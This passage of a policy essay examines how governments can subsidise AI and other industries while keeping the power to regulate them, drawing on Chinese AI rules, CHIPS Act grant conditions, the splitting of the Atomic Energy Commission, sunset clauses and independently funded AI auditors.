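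The narrow claim has some support. Four of the six companies that Sun and Zeng name, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, are best known for facial recognition, and the research Zhang cites finds that government contracts were pivotal to that industry's rise. So an industry built up by state purchases was well represented among those who commented on the draft. But the other two, Baidu and Xiaomi, grew mainly by selling to the public, and six companies are too few to show that recipients of public money lobbied harder than others.

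The 2023 changes show that an industry can get softer rules without funding election campaigns. They are much weaker evidence that companies caused the softening, since the ministries had their own reasons to want growth. To influence an official, a Chinese company may only need to point to a growth target that the official already has to meet.

### Rules that protect political control

Many Chinese AI rules exist mainly to stop AI from weakening the party's control of public debate. Chinese internet law has restricted online content since 2000, long before the AI plan, so the rules on political speech came first. The 2023 text softened duties on data quality and removed the ban on profiling, but it kept the security assessment for services that can influence opinion. The same companies and ministries commented on and negotiated both kinds of duty, which suggests that the leadership's priorities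 decided what survived. The contrast isn't perfect, because the 2023 text also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining, which concerned illegal content.

A rule that keeps chatbots from discussing forbidden politics is weak evidence that the government would also make developers test models for dangerous abilities. Companies that accept censorship as a condition of doing business in China might still fight an expensive testing requirement, and the ministries might side with them.

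The 2026 rules on human-like AI are closer to safety rules in the usual sense. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself, according to a University of Cologne blog. The CAC published its draft in December 2025 and issued the final rules with four other agencies in April 2026. Comparing the two versions would better test whether Chinese companies and ministries weaken user protections, because much less of the draft concerns political control.

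## Ways to support an industry and keep the power to regulate it

South Korea's science ministry and China's planning agency both promote AI and help write its rules, and both countries have eased their early AI rules. A government that wants both an AI industry and safety rules can try to protect its power to regulate while it is handing out support, because companies still need its help then.

### Conditions on public money

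*Conditionality* means attaching duties to public support, so that a company that breaks them loses the support or has to repay it. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, count a requirement as a condition only if it covers something that the support doesn't already pay for. An export subsidy isn't conditional just because it increases exports, but it becomes conditional if the exporter also has to train its workers.

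Their framework covers what a condition is meant to change, such as the price of the product or the use of the profits, and whether its terms are fixed or negotiable. It also covers how the state and the company share losses and gains, and whether anyone can measure compliance. A regulator could check whether a company gave a laboratory access to a model 30 days before release, but would have no way to measure compliance with a duty to "develop AI responsibly".

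In this account, conditions work when officials are close enough to companies to know what they can do, but independent enough to punish them. South Korea in the 1960s gave cheap credit to companies that met export targets. In the 1970s it gave large subsidies to steel, shipbuilding and other heavy industries, and their output more than doubled relative to other sectors. But Mazzucato and Rodrik also cite critics who say that the favoured conglomerates became entrenched in Korean politics and sometimes needed huge bailouts. Conditions seem able to make a company perform without stopping it from gaining political influence.

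The American chip grants are a useful recent test because their terms and amendments are public. *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Commerce Department amended 14 companies' contracts between January 2025 and April 2026.

| Condition | Where it came from | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment only after the company reaches a milestone | Contract | Held for all 24 milestones that 11 companies completed; removed for Intel |
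| Finish by a final date or risk repaying the grant | Contract | One company got later dates |
| Share unusually high profits with the government | Contract, for 27 of the first 40 projects | Removed for at least two projects |
| Provide childcare for employees | Contract | Removed for some companies |
| Spend no grant money on dividends or share buybacks | Law | Kept, even for Intel |
| Limit new chip factories in China and certain other countries | Law | Kept, even for Intel |

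Intel's contract changed the most. In August 2025 the company gave the government shares and received the remaining $5.7 billion of its grant at once, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. The new contract counts Intel's projects as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. A clause still lets the department reclaim money from unfinished projects, but the department considers all of Intel's projects finished. By April 2026, Intel had received about 60% of all the money the programme had paid out.

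Most of the conditions that survived were ones Congress had written into law. Officials could drop the others by agreement with the company. A safety condition would therefore probably last longer if it were written into the law that funds a programme rather than into the contracts.

The government's new stake, worth $8.9 billion at the time of the deal, also gives it a reason to protect Intel. At that price, a rule that cut Intel's value by a tenth would cost the government about $890 million.

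The repayment clauses are not yet known to have been used against a chip maker. Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that the department had publicly withdrawn or reduced by July 2026. Oversight is also weak. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*, the GAO found that the department relied mainly on risk documents from before the awards and had no documented procedures for monitoring fraud controls afterwards.

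### A safety condition on computing time

A similar contract could cover AI safety. Suppose a ministry gives a developer €100 million of time on a public supercomputer, in four equal parts over two years. In return, the developer must have an independent laboratory test each new model before release. If it releases an untested model, it loses any remaining time and repays the value of the time it has used. Suppose also that skipping the test would earn the developer an extra €30 million, and that the ministry has a 50% chance of finding out.

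| Parts already used | Expected loss if the developer only loses the remaining time | Expected loss if it also repays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €37.5 million | €50 million |
| 2 | €25 million | €50 million |
| 3 | €12.5 million | €50 million |
| 4 | €0 | €50 million |

Requiring repayment keeps the whole €100 million at risk for as long as the condition lasts. Without it, skipping the test becomes profitable once the developer has used half the time. Repayment deters the developer only if it believes the ministry will collect. If it expects the ministry to waive the penalty in half of cases, its expected loss falls to €25 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable again.

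A start-up may also have no money left to repay, so the ministry could ask for a bank guarantee at the start. A bigger gap is that developers who buy their own chips never sign the contract. The largest American technology companies don't need public computing time, but they do want land, power connections and government contracts, so a government could attach the same condition to those.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

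In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), an official history, attributes the hurry mostly to fear of falling behind other countries, above all the Soviet Union. One commissioner called the competition a "nuclear power race". From 1955 the AEC offered utilities research in its own laboratories, research contracts and a seven-year waiver of the usual charges for nuclear fuel.

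The two jobs soon came into conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

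The commissioners granted the permit that August by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority said that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". But the permit required the company to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor.

By the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was taking money from safety research on ordinary reactors to develop breeder reactors. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might fail, because about 90% of the water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The test model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the result was not conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public and from its congressional oversight committee, which damaged the agency's credibility.

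President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and development. Safety was one reason for the split, but President Nixon had asked for a new agency during the energy crisis partly to speed up reactor licensing.

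Walker judges that development goals could no longer override safety decisions so easily. This is plausible, though Walker was the NRC's own historian and also credits the AEC's staff with imposing strict requirements against the industry's wishes. Separation did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where about half of a reactor's core melted, although very little radiation escaped. The NRC then tightened its rules and stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant.

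The NRC is now under pressure to weigh growth again. An executive order of May 2025 directed it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). In October 2026 it completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). Applicants for commercial licences can now rely on test data from reactor programmes of the Energy and War departments. The NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate safety, and it will still make its own assessment. But the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the NRC now gives more weight to evidence from an agency that promotes the industry.

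In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts about the Detroit breeder reactor the AEC had overridden in 1956. The committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The Detroit reactor would still have qualified for review as a new design. The committee's chairman supports the change, which may be a sensible use of the experts' time. Putting promotion and regulation in separate agencies stops officials from weighing a reactor's safety against their own programme, but both agencies still answer to a president who may want faster growth.

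### Duties that start automatically and subsidies that end

A legislature can also impose a duty that takes effect later, on a fixed date or when something measurable happens. The town council could decide now that the cold-storage rule will begin when the tenth food truck arrives. The owners of the first three trucks have little reason to fight it, and the council won't need to vote again.

AI laws, including those in the EU, South Korea, California and New York, mostly use computing power to decide which models face stricter rules. Developers can estimate it before they train a model, and officials can check it afterwards. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. A capability test would measure the danger more directly. For example, strict security duties could begin once a laboratory finds that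 a model can break into a well-protected network without help. Because those duties would be expensive, the developer would have a reason to want a low score, so it should not choose the test or the tester.

The gain in time may be small. In the earlier illustration, a subsidised industry doubles its strength every year and can block any new rule after three years. If repealing a rule takes twice as much strength as blocking one, a rule already on the books is safe for four years, a gain of one year. If the industry's strength grew by 50% a year instead, the gain would be about 1.7 years.

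A legislature can postpone any date it has set, as the EU did with its high-risk duties, and dates in contracts can be changed too. One American chip maker got later deadlines for two projects, including the date after which the government could reclaim its money, because it wanted to add another project first. A date offers less protection if a ministry can change it alone, as in South Korea, than if a parliament has to vote.

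Legislators could also discourage companies from seeking delays by paying a subsidy only while the safety rule is in force. A company that obtained a postponement would then lose its subsidy. The legislature could remove this condition, but it would have to defend paying companies and freeing them from the rule in the same vote.

When a subsidy has an end date, the industry has to win a new vote to keep its support. The ethanol tax credit expired this way in 2011, though the mandate that mattered more to distillers did not expire. American chip makers now face a similar deadline. The 2026 fiscal year was the last with new grant money, and the 35% tax credit covers only factories whose construction begins before 31 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may consider providing more support.

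An end date does little if companies don't believe it. According to a 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, chip makers began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed a subsidy bill, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. Companies that expect an extension may likewise build as if the support were permanent, and by Coate and Morris's argument, they would then fight harder to keep it. Still, each renewal lets legislators ask for new obligations in return.

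### Paying for a counterweight

Dewatripont and Roland's idea of creating a constituency for each reform suggests funding people who gain from safety rules, such as testing laboratories, auditors and experts who sit on standards committees. The nuclear case gives this idea some support. Researchers at the AEC's own test site discovered the possible cooling problem. In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at another AEC-funded laboratory, argued that the agency's radiation limits would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most specialists thought the two men greatly overstated the danger, but in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases from plants about a hundredfold, partly to undercut its critics.

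However, the AEC also controlled the safety researchers' budget and diverted part of it. A change of government can be even more disruptive. The Commerce Department had awarded Natcast, a non-profit, $7.4 billion to run the national chip research centre. In August 2025 the department cancelled the award, saying that Natcast's creation had broken federal law, and reclaimed most of the money already paid. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month. An AI testing institute that depends on one ministry's grant could disappear just as quickly, so it would be safer with a budget fixed in law and several sources of income.

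AI companies have begun to bring in outside assessors themselves. Under the White House Accord, six companies are to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

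Outside assessors with access to a company can see things that no published test would show. But they depend on the company for that access and, if it pays them, for income. A company may not invite an assessor back after a harsh report, and other companies may notice. The NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants don't have this problem, because the plant's owner neither hires them nor decides whether they may enter.

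A levy could help a government keep its power to regulate an industry it supports. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a public fund and an agency assigned the auditors, no auditor would lose a client by reporting bad news. Large firms might still try to influence the agency's choices. Paying academics or consumer groups to sit on a standards committee would reduce the share of members who work for the industry, though the new members would face similar pressure.

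### Keeping market power out of politics

Callander proposes to let the AI industry grow but make it harder for companies to turn their economic weight into political power. One way is to delegate regulation to an independent agency. Companies would then have to persuade Congress to overrule the agency, which often takes 60 votes in the Senate instead of 51. The industry might still capture the agency, but Callander suggests this would be less likely with a new agency devoted to AI, and asks how finance would look if the consumer finance agency had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s.

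A more modest option is to name one existing agency as the AI regulator in advance. American agencies often have overlapping powers, so companies can look for the most lenient one. Legislators would also decide early whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the regulator, which affects what kind of evidence it will take seriously.

The consumer finance agency is also a warning, because Congress cut its funding in 2025 through a budget law that needed only a simple majority. Mexico abolished its independent telecom regulator, and the US president gave the NRC its new instructions without any vote. Independence therefore helps against companies that lobby legislators one at a time, but much less against a government that agrees with the companies.

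Callander also proposes structuring the industry so that no company has all the sources of political influence. A law could keep the richest part, perhaps the makers of large models, separate from the companies with the most employees and the most popular products. The two groups' interests might then diverge, and each would have reason to tell regulators about the other's risks.

Separate companies can still cooperate, however. America's savings and loans were thousands of mostly local lenders, and their association was powerful partly because it had members almost everywhere. Breaking up AI companies could similarly give more constituencies a company to defend. Companies can also become rivals without a law separating them. Anthropic and OpenAI's president, for example, have opposing election funds. The case for separation is stronger where a safety rule would burden one part of the industry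 and benefit another.

### The political strength these measures need

A government that can write strict conditions, fund independent testers and divide companies could perhaps pass the safety rule directly. This objection mostly holds for Callander's structural proposal, because AI companies would probably resist separation more strongly than a testing duty.

A government can attach safety reforms to support that an industry wants. In the 1950s US utilities would not build nuclear reactors without more insurance, and private insurers offered only $60 million per reactor. Congress wanted the reactors too, and in 1957 it added $500 million of government cover. Senator Clinton Anderson attached three reforms that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) disliked. They made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent statutory body, required its reports on licences to be published and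 required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC accepted them to avoid endangering the insurance. The committee still exists almost 70 years later, though with a narrower role.

Anderson needed less influence to add conditions to a bill that the industry and the AEC badly wanted than he would have needed to pass those conditions alone. The bargain also depended on timing, because utilities that already had their insurance would have had no reason to accept a public hearing. American AI companies currently want a tax credit for data centres and a national law that overrides state rules, and Congress could attach a testing requirement to either.
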